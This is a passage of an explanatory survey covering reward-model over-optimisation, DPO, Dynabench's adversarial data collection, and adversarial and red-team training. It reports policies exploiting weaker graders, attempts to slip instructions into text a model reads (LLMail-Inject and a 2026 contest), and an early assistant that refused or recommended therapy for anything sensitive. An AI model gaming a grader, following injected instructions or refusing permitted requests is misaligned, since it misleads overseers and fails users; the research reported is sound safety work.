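The problem remains in newer training methods, though. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using a weaker AI grader that marked answers against rubrics. Every 20 steps, that grader and a stronger one marked the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker grader's score kept rising to 72%. A difference in leniency alone could explain the gap between the scores, but not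 why one fell while the other rose. Ignoring a random half of the rubric criteria at each training step reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it.

More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the 2022 design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the limit on the possible gain grows with the square root of either the logarithm of the number of comparisons or the KL from the starting policy, whichever is smaller. Leaving constants aside, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit by only about 40%. The practical advice is to let the policy move further only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

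For the smallest reward models, a curve based on the square root of the logarithm explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, the plain logarithm explained 99.0%, and a straight line explained 57.1%. The experiment therefore provides much stronger evidence against linear growth than for including the square root.

### Which comparisons to collect

As the Pong experiment showed, a reward model can go wrong once the policy behaves in ways that people haven't judged. When annotators compare the current policy's answers, they can mark down habits it has just picked up, such as padding, and the reward model can learn from those judgements.

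Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit. Suppose a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Every round contributes (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)), and k of them add up to

R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

The extra term, b·d·log k, is the gain from fresh feedback. It grows by the same amount each time the number of rounds doubles, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from eight to 16. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same across rounds and that the distances can be added together. The researchers did not test it with repeated rounds. InstructGPT got little of this benefit because few of its rankings came from later rounds.

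Within a round, someone still has to decide which pairs of responses to show annotators. If the reward model gives one response a 99% chance of being preferred, the annotator will almost always agree, and the update will be tiny. The reward model can learn more from pairs near 50%, but only if its uncertainty comes from a lack of information. If people are split on which response is better, another judgement will not resolve that uncertainty.

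Christiano and colleagues used three reward models to choose clips, and comparing such models' predictions can help to show whether two answers are equally good or the models are unsure which is better. If all three give answer A a 50% chance of being preferred, the answers may be equally good. If they give 90%, 50% and 10%, at least two of them are wrong, and the comparison is worth asking a person to make. This method has had mixed results, possibly because the pairs the models disagree on are often unlike most of what the policy produces.

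Aouad and colleagues' theory suggests a limit to how much clever selection can help when developers fix the pairs in advance. With a large dataset, comparing every pair within one group of answers achieves a gain within a factor of about 1.4 of the best possible. They leave open whether choosing each pair based on the results of earlier comparisons might do better.

### Direct preference optimisation

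Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the objective has an exact solution that makes the separate reward model unnecessary. Their method, DPO, starts from the same objective without the pretraining term. For a given reward, define a new policy q:

q(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

This takes the starting model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of q:

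r(x, y) = β log( q(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Putting this into the objective in place of r(x, y) leaves

β log Z(x) − β × average of log( π(y|x) / q(y|x) )

The first term does not depend on the policy π. The average in the second term is the KL divergence between π and q, which is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The best possible policy is therefore q.

The formula for q also shows how weak InstructGPT's penalty was. One extra point of reward multiplies the odds of an answer by e^(1/β). With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, that is e^50, or about 5 followed by 21 zeros. A policy trained all the way to the optimum would almost always write the answers that the reward model scores highest.

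Nobody can calculate Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible text. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( β log( q(A|x) / π₀(A|x) ) − β log( q(B|x) / π₀(B|x) ) )

DPO replaces q with π, the policy in training, and uses the reward model's loss, −log P(the choice the person made), so the comparisons train the policy directly. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has raised the logarithm of the chosen answer's probability by 4 and lowered that of the rejected answer by 6. The difference between these changes, multiplied by β, is 0.1 × (4 + 6) = 1, so the predicted probability of the person's choice is 0.731 and the loss is 0.313, the same as for rewards of 1.2 and 0.2.

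Each update makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the change is larger when the model's implied ranking of the two is wrong. A simpler version without this weighting could make the model's text incoherent.

DPO needs only two networks, the policy and the starting model, and a fixed set of comparisons. PPO as OpenAI used it also needs a reward model and a value function, and the policy has to keep generating new answers throughout training.

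In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO. On the Reddit posts that Stiennon and colleagues had used, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. When people compared the two methods, they chose DPO's summary 58% of the time. The test on dialogue is less informative, because the third-party PPO model that Rafailov and colleagues used never beat an untuned baseline.

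DPO loses the ability to score new answers during training. InstructGPT's reward model could score answers to prompts that had no human rankings. Basic DPO learns only from prompts with comparisons, and the answers compared often come from a different model. This did no visible harm in the summarisation tests. PPO had extra prompts there and still did worse than DPO, even on news articles that neither method had trained on. Developers can collect fresh comparisons on a DPO model's own answers, but each new round needs more human judgements.

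The loss also depends only on the difference between how likely the two answers are. Training can reduce it by making both less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. The lost probability then goes to other answers, possibly ones nobody has compared.

Over-optimisation also occurs without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined DPO and related methods, and measured quality by GPT-4's preferences. The reinforcement learning curve from 2022 fitted the results well, with half the error of a simple quadratic. Adding a correction for length to the objective did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

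## How does Dynabench use people to find a model's mistakes?

Rankings show which of a model's answers people prefer, but only for prompts already collected. On Dynabench, a website that Facebook (now Meta) built for AI researchers, people look for inputs that a model gets wrong and other people get right. Researchers call this adversarial data collection, and they call the model being tested the target model.

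Facebook built Dynabench because fixed tests, known as benchmarks, were losing their usefulness as models matched human scores on them more quickly. According to Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), researchers took about 18 years to reach human-level scores on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and about six years to pass them on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs. They took about a year on GLUE, a collection of language tests. Kiela and colleagues point out that GLUE's creators had said the methods of the time could not solve it.

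Models with these scores still failed on simple material. Adding one relevant sentence to a passage could make a question-answering model go wrong. Some of the high scores came from accidental clues in the tests. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, mention a set of questions about pictures in which "2" was the right answer to 39% of the questions starting with "how many". A model could learn to answer "2" without using the picture. A fixed test with this flaw gives a model credit for this habit, but a person who notices the habit can write a question that exposes it.

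Dynabench launched on 24 September 2020, according to the date on Meta AI's announcement. SiliconANGLE's *Facebook’s Dynabench tool fools neural networks to advance AI research* (2020) covered the launch the same day, and a post by Facebook AI (2021) marked the first anniversary exactly a year later. MLCommons, the industry consortium that later took Dynabench over, incorrectly gives the year as 2018. *Dynamic Benchmarks* reported that Facebook wrote "We won't know until we try" about whether the method would work, in the site's list of common questions.

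### One example from start to finish

One of the four original tasks was natural language inference, which means deciding whether a statement follows from a passage. The annotator sees the passage, called the context, and a target label: "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" or "neither". The annotator then tries to write a statement that fits this label but that the model will label differently.

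In one case, the annotator worked from a news story about a goose that ran onto a rugby pitch during a game. The crowd chanted its name as the players escorted it off. For the target label "definitely correct", the annotator wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name, but the model predicted "neither". The annotator explained that people chanting a name must think they know it, and guessed that the system had treated the statement as ambiguous because of the word "believed".

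Annotators see the probability the model gives to each label, which can help them plan their next attempt when one fails. Two other people then check any statement the model got wrong. If both agree with the writer's label, as they did about the goose, the model's mistake counts as a confirmed error. If they disagree with each other, a third person decides. If the checkers agree on a different label, it replaces the writer's, and if nobody agrees, the researchers discard the example.

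Nie and colleagues collected the goose example before Dynabench existed, and their data became the first three rounds of its language inference task. Dynabench added a tool called "inspect model", which estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction. It uses integrated gradients, a method that moves step by step from a blank input to the real one and adds up how sensitive the output is to each word at each step. An annotator who learns that "stinks" pushes a model towards a negative verdict can put the word into a glowing restaurant review. Meta AI's example follows praise for the tacos with "It stinks I won't be able to go back there anytime soon!"

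Dynabench also invites people to explain why their label is right and why the model failed or, if it succeeded, why it might have failed. For the fourth round of language inference, the researchers collected these two explanations separately.

Nie and colleagues hired people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They paid a bonus for each error that other people confirmed, and raised the pay as the rounds got harder. Without this check, the easiest way to "fool" a model would be to write a statement that doesn't fit its label. For volunteers, Dynabench had a leaderboard of those who had fooled models most successfully, and its developers planned to add badges.

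When checkers agree with an annotator, it does not always mean that the model was wrong. One context said that a man called Greg gave a survey all the information he felt comfortable sharing. The annotator wrote that he gave some of it, intending this to be "definitely incorrect", and both checkers agreed. The model predicted "definitely correct", and by strict logic it was right, since anyone who gives all of something also gives some of it. In another example, an annotator working in 2019 read about a 2004 film called *Toolbox Murders* and the 1978 original of the same name, and wrote that *Toolbox Murders* was both 41 and 15 years old. The checkers accepted this, but it stopped being true the following year.

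### Three rounds of language inference

In each round, researchers collect examples from people trying to fool a fixed target model. They then train a stronger model, partly on the new examples, and people try to fool that one. Nie and colleagues ran three rounds. The table shows how much harder the models became to fool, and how well a model did after training on data from all three rounds.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
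|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | BERT | RoBERTa, several copies | RoBERTa, several copies, more data |
| Examples collected | about 19,000 | about 47,000 | about 103,000 |
| Model disagreed with the writer | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
| Other people confirmed the error | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Average tries per context | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Average time per confirmed error | 3 min 19 s | 5 min 55 s | 4 min 44 s |
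| Later RoBERTa's accuracy on the test set | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |

BERT and RoBERTa are language models from 2018 and 2019 that researchers often adapted to classify text. The first target was a BERT model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, two large collections of ordinary examples. For Round 2, the researchers switched to the stronger RoBERTa and added a fact-checking dataset and the examples from Round 1 to the training data. They trained several copies from different random starting points and picked one at random for each turn, so that annotators couldn't exploit the quirks of a single copy. For Round 3, they added the examples from Round 2. They also took contexts from news, fiction, court and debate transcripts and how-to guides, whereas the earlier rounds had used only Wikipedia.

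The new contexts probably explain why the confirmed error rate rose slightly in Round 3. The rate on Wikipedia passages alone kept falling, to 6.9%. The drop after Round 1 is harder to interpret, because the researchers also raised the limit on tries from five to ten. If a person never fooled the model on a context, that context could now add ten failed tries to the count instead of five, which lowers the rate even if the model is no better.

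When other people checked the model's apparent errors, they agreed with the writer on 62% in Round 1 but only 49% in the later rounds, when the model had improved. Without this check, the later models would have looked about twice as easy to fool as they were.

The researchers built each round's test set only from confirmed errors, so the Round 1 target scored zero on the Round 1 test. The RoBERTa models that served as targets in the later rounds scored 19.3% on the Round 2 test and 20.4% on the Round 3 test, below the 33% expected from random guessing. Because the errors came from different copies of RoBERTa, these low scores suggest that annotators had found weaknesses the copies shared.

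After training on all three rounds, RoBERTa still got less than half the answers right in Rounds 2 and 3, although it scored 92.6% on SNLI. A version that saw only the statements, without the passages, did nearly as well on those rounds, scoring 46.3% and 42.8%. Nie and colleagues took this as a sign of how hard the tests were. But both scores are well above the 33% expected from guessing, so the wording of the statements must still have revealed some answers.

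The tests were also harder for the kind of model people had been trying to beat. XLNet, which had never been a target, did worse than RoBERTa on SNLI and Round 1, but better on Round 2 (50.7%) and Round 3 (48.3%). To reduce this problem, Kiela and colleagues suggest using a mix of models as the target. They also suggest testing new models on every round instead of only the latest, because annotators might otherwise concentrate on one weakness while an older one returned.

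An expert sorted 500 examples from each round by the kind of reasoning they needed. Numerical reasoning, mostly about dates and ages, featured in 38% of the examples from Round 1, 32% from Round 2 and far fewer from Round 3. The choice of passages probably explains much of this, since Wikipedia articles often give dates in their first line. More than half of the examples in every round needed a fact from outside the passage, such as that lampposts don't usually move.

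### Hate speech and minimal edits

Crowdworkers were a poor fit for hate speech because it is hard to judge what counts as hate speech and the work is distressing. For *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) instead hired and trained 20 annotators, who worked flexible hours over four months at £16 an hour. They wrote 41,255 entries in four rounds, and experts reviewed the disputed ones.

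The first target model had trained on about 469,000 entries from 11 existing datasets, and the annotators' entries fooled it 54.7% of the time. It was wrong about 64.6% of the harmless entries and 49.2% of the hateful ones. Existing detectors often react to a slur or the name of a group, whatever the sentence means. The overall rate fell to 34.3%, 27.8% and 27.7% over the next three rounds. By the last round, the model was wrong more often about hateful entries (31.7%) than harmless ones (23.7%). Across the rounds where annotators recorded the type of hate, threats fooled the models least often (18.2% of the time), while subtle animosity fooled them 46.4% of the time.

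From Round 2 on, half of the entries were perturbations, which are existing entries changed just enough to reverse the correct label. An annotator could turn an attack on Muslims into "Muslims are not a threat to the UK", or redirect abuse from an ethnic group to the local council. Spotting particular words doesn't help a model tell the two entries in such a pair apart, because they share nearly all their words but have opposite labels.

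Annotators made these edits without seeing the model's response. The error rate may therefore have fallen after Round 1 partly because half of the material no longer came from live attempts to fool the model. But Vidgen and colleagues note that annotators also got better at finding weaknesses, so the falling rate may understate the models' improvement. On HateCheck, a separate set of 3,728 test cases, accuracy rose from 60% for the first target model to 95% for the last. This check was not fully independent, because the researchers had given annotators hints in Round 2 about many of the known weaknesses it tests.

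The competitive setup had side effects. Some annotators in Round 2 reused one sentence many times, changing only the group it named, partly to cover more groups and partly to raise their success rate. The researchers banned these templates because a model could learn them too easily. They also found that a model did well on new entries by people whose writing it had trained on, but much worse on entries by others. From then on, they took about half of each test set from annotators who had written none of the training data.

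Annotators also agreed less as the entries became subtler. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, fell from 0.815 in Round 2 to 0.55 in Round 3 and 0.52 in Round 4. Adversarial collection pushes writers towards cases where the model fails, and in hate speech people disagree about many of those cases. A "model error" in Round 4 is therefore less certain to be a real mistake than one in Round 2.

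### A sentence to edit or a blank box

Repetition was also a problem in sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a sentence is positive, negative or neutral. In *DynaSent*, Potts, Geiger and colleagues (2020) ran small pilots of two ways of writing examples on Dynabench. Some workers started from a blank box, while others got a sentence from a Yelp review that they could edit until it fooled the model.

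Workers given a blank box repeated one trick in dozens of examples. They mentioned somebody else's opinion and then denied it, as in "They said it would be great, but they were wrong". Workers given a sentence to edit wrote longer examples with a more varied vocabulary, closer on both counts to sentences from real reviews. Most changed the sentence either slightly or a great deal, and almost nobody ignored it completely. From then on, the researchers only gave workers sentences to edit, and they kept the blank-box examples out of their test sets. The comparison supports giving workers a sentence to edit to get more natural writing, but Potts and colleagues did not report whether doing so also made the model easier to fool.

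Five people labelled each sentence, and a label counted only if at least three of them agreed on it. By this standard, workers fooled the model about 19% of the time. In an earlier round, the researchers had searched Yelp for likely mistakes, choosing half of their sentences from one-star reviews that a model had classified as positive or five-star reviews it had classified as negative. That model was wrong on 47% of the sentences they collected. It was also a weaker model, so comparing the two rates doesn't show that searching finds mistakes better than writing new sentences does. Still, searching existing text is an obvious first step while a model makes common mistakes.

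### The validated model error rate

Dynabench's main measure is the validated model error rate. It is the number of model errors that other people confirmed, divided by the total number of examples, including failed attempts. For language inference, Kiela and colleagues reported a rate of 33.24% on 170,294 examples:

0.3324 × 170,294 ≈ 56,600 confirmed errors

In the fourth task, question answering, an annotator writes a question about a Wikipedia passage and marks the words that answer it. The model's answer counts as wrong if it shares too few words with the annotator's. The table gives the 2021 figures for all four tasks, and the last column gives the rate that each task's own researchers reported, where available.

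| Task | Rounds | Examples | Validated model error rate | Confirmed errors (approx.) | Task researchers' figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language inference | 4 | 170,294 | 33.24% | 56,600 | 9.52% |
| Question answering | 2 | 36,406 | 33.74% | 12,300 | – |
| Sentiment | 3 | 19,975 | 35.00% | 7,000 | about 19% |
| Hate speech | 4 | 41,255 | 43.90% | 18,100 | 36.6% |

The two sets of error rates are inconsistent. Nie and colleagues' three rounds make up all but about 1,000 of the language inference examples but contain only about 16,000 confirmed errors. Even if the other 1,000 were all errors, the overall rate would be about 10%. It isn't clear how Kiela and colleagues arrived at 33.24%.

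For sentiment, the difference may come from sentences that checkers judged to be a mixture of positive and negative, a label the model could not give. There were at least 3,334 of these, and counting them as errors would raise the rate from 19% to about 36%. The task researchers' figures are safer to use because they come with a breakdown by round or an account of what counted as success.

Kiela and colleagues concluded from the high rates that language processing was "far from solved". They also warned against comparing the tasks, because the interfaces and target models differed. The rates also don't measure how often a model fails in ordinary use, because the annotators were trying to make it fail. Kiela and colleagues defended this focus on the worst case, arguing that it matters more than ordinary use for systems that people depend on.

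The method is expensive. Creating and checking an example cost about $1.00 for Adversarial NLI, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI. Kiela and colleagues expected the cost to rise as models improved and more attempts failed, but they hoped that each example would be more useful to researchers and that the tests would last longer. Meta AI went further and said the process "cannot saturate", which assumes that people will always be able to find new mistakes at a price someone will pay.

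### From fooling models to hosting contests

Dynabench gradually became a general service for testing models. In May 2021, Facebook AI announced an evaluation system in *Dynaboard* (2021). Researchers could upload models to it and rank them on speed, memory use, fairness and robustness as well as accuracy. Users chose how much weight to give each measure.

That September, Facebook let outside researchers set up their own tasks. They applied for approval and then wrote a short configuration file listing what annotators would enter, what the model would return and how to score it. The software used this file to build the web pages for writing and checking examples. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) reports that adding a task had previously taken months of programming. By then the site had 24 tasks, 559,229 examples and contributions from 5,595 crowdworkers. New projects included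 questions about images and hate speech written with emoji. But the organisers of a translation contest covering more than 10,000 language pairs used only the scoring and the leaderboard, and collected no examples from people.

MLCommons then took over the platform. In *Data-centric ML Research Working Group*, the consortium lists plans to add three tasks a year, possibly including a major one on safety, and to find a "sustainable funding model". Facebook paid for annotators at the launch, but later the people running a task had to find and pay their own.

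In 2023, Dynabench took submissions for the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on no more than 100 million words, roughly the number a child encounters by early adolescence. The organisers opened the portal on 1 June, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025). Entrants uploaded models for scoring on existing and newly released tests, and did not have to fool a model. BabyLM's 2026 leaderboard is on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. A contributor's profile page there, *Jaap Jumelet*, lists recent updates to the leaderboard.

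## Does training on adversarial examples make models better?

Developers can use examples that a model gets wrong to train its successor as well as to test it. These examples may provide what the model lacks, while ordinary examples mostly repeat what it can already do. But people may find mistakes peculiar to one model, and the next model may then learn to handle those and little else.

For a contest on Dynabench, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan wrote 100 questions about short passages, trying to fool a question-answering model (*Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, 2022). They noticed that the model favoured short answers, so they started asking for full ones. When they asked for the full location of a television show's plot, the model answered "South Pacific Ocean", and they marked it wrong because the passage mentioned a mysterious island somewhere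 in that ocean. They thought many of their successful questions were unnatural and probably not much use in real life. A model trained on such questions might learn to read more carefully or just to give longer answers.

### Questions written against stronger models

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) collected 10,000 training questions against each of three models, BiDAF (a system from 2017), BERT and RoBERTa. All three had been trained on SQuAD, a large collection of questions that people wrote without trying to beat a model. The task worked like question answering on Dynabench, and the researchers kept only the questions that the model got wrong. Annotators succeeded 59% of the time against BiDAF, 47% against BERT and 44% against RoBERTa.

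The researchers then trained new copies of RoBERTa on each set, and on 10,000 SQuAD questions about the same passages. The table shows the models' scores out of 100, based on how many words each answer shared with the annotator's. Natural Questions is a collection of questions that people typed into Google.

| Training questions | SQuAD | Natural Questions | Questions written against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
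| Ordinary (SQuAD) | 82.8 | 62.8 | 22.1 |
| Written against BiDAF | 80.0 | 66.9 | 39.9 |
| Written against BERT | 75.1 | 63.6 | 38.8 |
| Written against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 61.6 | 41.0 |

RoBERTa did worse on ordinary SQuAD questions when its training questions had been written to defeat a stronger model. Bartolo and colleagues suggested that annotators have to write less ordinary questions as the model they face gets stronger. Another possibility is that RoBERTa struggled to learn from questions chosen to defeat it.

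The last column is evidence against the worry that adversarial questions only exploit one model's oddities. Training on questions written against BiDAF, a much weaker and differently built model, helped RoBERTa with its own hard questions nearly as much as training on questions written against RoBERTa did. Some of the difficulty was specific to one copy of a model, though. A BERT model retrained on the same data from a different random start correctly answered about a fifth of the questions that the original had got wrong.

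A model also has to be able to learn from its failures, and BiDAF wasn't. After training on questions written to fool it, BiDAF scored 11.6 on new questions of the same kind, compared with 15.7 after training on ordinary questions.

The drop in scores on ordinary questions disappeared when the researchers trained on ordinary and adversarial questions together. RoBERTa scored 86.3 on SQuAD after training on all 87,599 SQuAD training questions, and between 86.5 and 86.7 when they added any one of the adversarial sets. Adding the questions written against RoBERTa also raised its score on such questions from 26.7 to 45.9.

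These comparisons favored models trained on SQuAD, because the SQuAD test questions came from the same project as the SQuAD training questions. That advantage had nothing to do with whether a target model was present. A fairer comparison would need ordinary and adversarial questions from the same pool of writers, working on the same passages at the same time.

### A randomised comparison

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues ran this comparison in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021). They randomly assigned writers to three groups. One group tried to fool a BERT model, another tried to fool a similar model, ELECTRA, and a control group wrote questions without a model. Each group was asked to write five questions about each of 10,000 passages, which were the first 100 words of Wikipedia articles.

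All the writers earned $0.75 for a set of five questions, which took two or three minutes. Those working against a model earned another $0.15 for each question it got wrong, so they could double their pay. In total, 984 people took part, 741 of them as writers. A separate group checked about a fifth of the questions, and the researchers threw out all of a writer's work if at least 20% of their checked questions failed. The study took seven months and cost about $50,000.

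If people chose their own task, those who enjoy puzzles might pick the adversarial one, and they might write unusual questions whatever the task. Random assignment prevents this, so a consistent difference between the groups' questions must come from the task. In this study, however, the task included the bonus as well as the model, so the results can't show whether writers would behave the same way if they saw the model fail but earned nothing extra for it.

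Each group wrote about 50,000 questions, but the training sets were much smaller because the researchers matched them passage by passage. If two of the five questions about a volcano fooled BERT, for example, the researchers put those two in a "fooled" set. They then drew two of the same five at random for a "random" set, and two of the control group's questions about the volcano for an ordinary set. This gave three sets of about 11,300 questions each for BERT, and three of about 14,600 each for ELECTRA.

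The table shows how often RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer, in per cent, after training on each of the BERT sets.

| Test | Fooled BERT | Random attempts to fool BERT | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beat the AI* questions written against RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| DROP (also written against a model) | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| Natural Questions | 41.6 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| SQuAD | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
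| NewsQA | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| TriviaQA | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |

Adversarial training helped most on other adversarial tests. When the researchers added each set to 23,100 original questions, RoBERTa scored 9.1, 9.3 and 6.2 points higher on the three *Beat the AI* tests with the set of questions that had fooled a model than with the ordinary set. But training ELECTRA on questions written against it helped no more than training it on ordinary ones.

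On 12 question-answering datasets from other projects, models trained on ordinary questions usually scored higher than models trained on adversarial ones. BERT did significantly better with ordinary questions on nine of the 12, and by more than ten points on six. The main exception was DROP, whose questions people had also written to fool a model.

Training on a random sample of all the attempts to fool the model usually worked better than training only on the successful ones. Kaushik and colleagues concluded that the process of trying to fool a model may matter more than succeeding. Another possible reason is that when a writer attaches a wrong answer to a question, a model that answers correctly appears to have been fooled, so the successful attempts contain a larger share of the writers' mistakes. As in Adversarial NLI, many of the model's apparent errors may not have been real, and most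 of the questions in this study went unchecked.

The incentive also changed what people asked about. Each held-out set had 1,130 questions, and the number beginning with "when" was 148 in the ordinary set, 103 in the random set and 50 in the fooled set. BERT was probably good at dates, and writers learned not to ask about them. A model trained on the fooled set therefore gets few questions about dates, though ordinary tests still include them.

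Mixing in ordinary questions helped here too, but less than in *Beat the AI*. With the original questions added, adversarial training matched ordinary training on more of the outside datasets. But on SearchQA, BERT got 11.3% right after training on the original questions alone, 8.7% when the researchers added the fooled set, and 13.6% when they added the ordinary set instead.

The different mixtures may explain much of this. In *Beat the AI*, ordinary questions outnumbered adversarial ones by nearly nine to one, while here the ratio was about two to one. Bartolo and colleagues also compared adding adversarial questions with adding nothing, whereas Kaushik and colleagues compared it with adding the same number of ordinary questions. The second comparison is closer to the choice facing someone who can pay for 11,000 more questions.

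### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that one round was not enough to show the benefit. Over more rounds, annotators would have to find new kinds of examples each time the model improved, so the examples from all the rounds might cover most of what a model needs to learn.

Running 20 rounds at full scale would have cost too much, so the researchers used only ten paragraphs, from old books on subjects such as yellow fever and the life of Michael Faraday. Annotators wrote statements that did or did not follow from a paragraph. One group worked without a model, and another tried to fool a RoBERTa model that never changed. A third tried to fool a RoBERTa model that the researchers retrained after every round, which took about a day. Each group wrote 11,000 statements, of which about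 7,000 passed checks by at least three other people.

The test set had about 1,000 statements on the same ten paragraphs, which the researchers and five other specialists wrote without trying to fool a model. After four rounds, the model trained on ordinary statements was still ahead. By the end, the model trained on statements written against the changing target got 84.4% right. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary statements, which implies that the latter scored about 79%. The model trained on statements written against the fixed target scored between the two, and people scored 93.2%.

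Adversarial statements cost about twice as much each, but accuracy from training on ordinary ones soon levelled off, so paying for more ordinary statements would have achieved little. Part of the reason may be that their wording more often revealed the correct label. A model that saw the statements without the paragraphs labelled 75.4% of the ordinary ones correctly, compared with 69.7% of those written against the changing target.

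Most of the benefit also carried over to a different model, ALBERT. It scored 83.1% when trained on the ordinary statements, 84.6% on those written against the fixed model and 85.8% on those written against the changing one. ALBERT made about 16% fewer errors with the best collection than with the ordinary one, compared with 26% fewer for RoBERTa, so some of the advantage may have been specific to RoBERTa, the target model.

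### Rounds, passages or tests?

The number of rounds explains part of the disagreement. Wallace and colleagues' results after four rounds agree in direction with Kaushik and colleagues' results after one. But more rounds also meant more data, and more than half of ALBERT's gain over ordinary data came from statements written against a model that was never updated. Updating the model helped, but it can't have been the only cause of the gain.

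The total amount of data doesn't explain the disagreement either, because Kaushik and colleagues had more of it. But their 11,330 questions were spread over 3,412 passages, about three each, while Wallace and colleagues ended with nearly 700 statements per paragraph. Obvious questions are still useful when a passage has only three. By the time a paragraph has nearly 700 statements, people writing without a target model have probably made all the obvious ones, while a target model gives writers a reason to look for less obvious ones.

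The choice of test matters most for anyone deciding whether to use adversarial training. Wallace and colleagues tested their models mainly on the paragraphs used in training. Adversarial training improved accuracy on those paragraphs, but on two outside datasets all three models did about as well as the model the researchers had started from. Kaushik and colleagues, by contrast, found losses on outside datasets. The two studies differed in several ways that might explain this, including the task and how thoroughly labels were checked.

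Neither team varied only the number of passages, so the effect of breadth is still a guess. Testing it would take many rounds on thousands of passages, followed by tests on material from other sources. *Beat the AI* offers the best sign that such a project might work: training on questions written against BiDAF improved RoBERTa's score on Natural Questions by about four points. But BiDAF was the weakest model that questions were written against, and the gain disappeared when the questions targeted stronger models.

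There are also theoretical reasons to doubt that more rounds always help. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, assumed that annotators can find all of a model's errors and that each new model gets at most a small fraction ε of its training data wrong. After three rounds, a majority vote of the three models has an error of around ε² (0.25% if ε is 5%), because the vote is wrong only when at least two models fail on the same example. Further improvement isn't guaranteed after that. Each round's examples make up a smaller share of the growing dataset, so a new model can get old examples wrong again and still keep its overall error below ε.

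This is a worst case, and it doesn't contradict the gains that Wallace and colleagues found after many rounds. But when Shirali and colleagues simulated the process on photographs and on SNLI, the error stopped falling before it reached zero, even though zero was possible. Label mistakes make the problem worse, because no model can get randomly labeled examples right, so annotators keep finding "errors" there and the dataset fills up with them.

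### From wrong answers to harmful ones

In question answering, an adversarial example includes the right answer, but someone who gets a chat assistant to write a harmful reply still has to show the model what it should have written.

Bai, Jones and colleagues ran into this problem at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and described it in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Annotators talked with a 52-billion-parameter model that gave two replies at each turn. For helpfulness data, they asked for help with a task and chose the better reply. For harmlessness data, they tried to get the model to behave badly (red-teaming) and chose the more harmful reply. The conversation then continued from the chosen reply.

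Training on both kinds of comparison produced a model that was helpful and much harder to lead into harmful behaviour than one trained for helpfulness alone. But earlier versions gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

Bai and colleagues traced this to how they had collected the data. Because annotators always chose the worse reply, conversations got steadily more harmful, and the model rarely saw a good reply to a harmful request after the opening turn. The model could learn from the comparisons what to avoid, but the easiest way to avoid it was to refuse, and a model that refuses everything has little left to learn. The researchers wanted a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the person out of it, which they called a "hostage negotiator". They planned to have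 annotators choose the best reply in future. In the meantime, they used more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, which partly fixed the problem.

The project also retrained its models about once a week for five weeks, but this part involved no red-teaming and produced 22,000 helpfulness comparisons and no harmlessness ones. In a controlled test, the researchers trained one model on about 44,000 early comparisons and another on a mixture of the same size that included comparisons of newer models' replies. Annotators preferred the second model. This result supports collecting feedback on a model's current behaviour, but it isn't evidence that repeated rounds of attack make a model safer.

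### Attack data in recent safety training

Researchers were still using Bai and colleagues' harmlessness comparisons in 2025, for example in *More is Less*, but public contests now supply far more attacks. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) released about 460,000 contest entries, written by people and machines. The entrants tried to slip instructions into text that a model would read. The organisers of a similar contest, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), gave AI companies the full record of successful and failed attacks on their models but left most of the attacks out of the public release.

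People can also contribute by labelling attacks that they didn't write. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used human labels for 2,177 conversations in which an attacker works towards a harmful goal over several turns. The labellers marked whether each turn showed harmful intent, what kind of harm it involved and how severe it was. The researchers used these labels, with explanations written by a Claude model, to train a small model that monitors a conversation and warns the main model.

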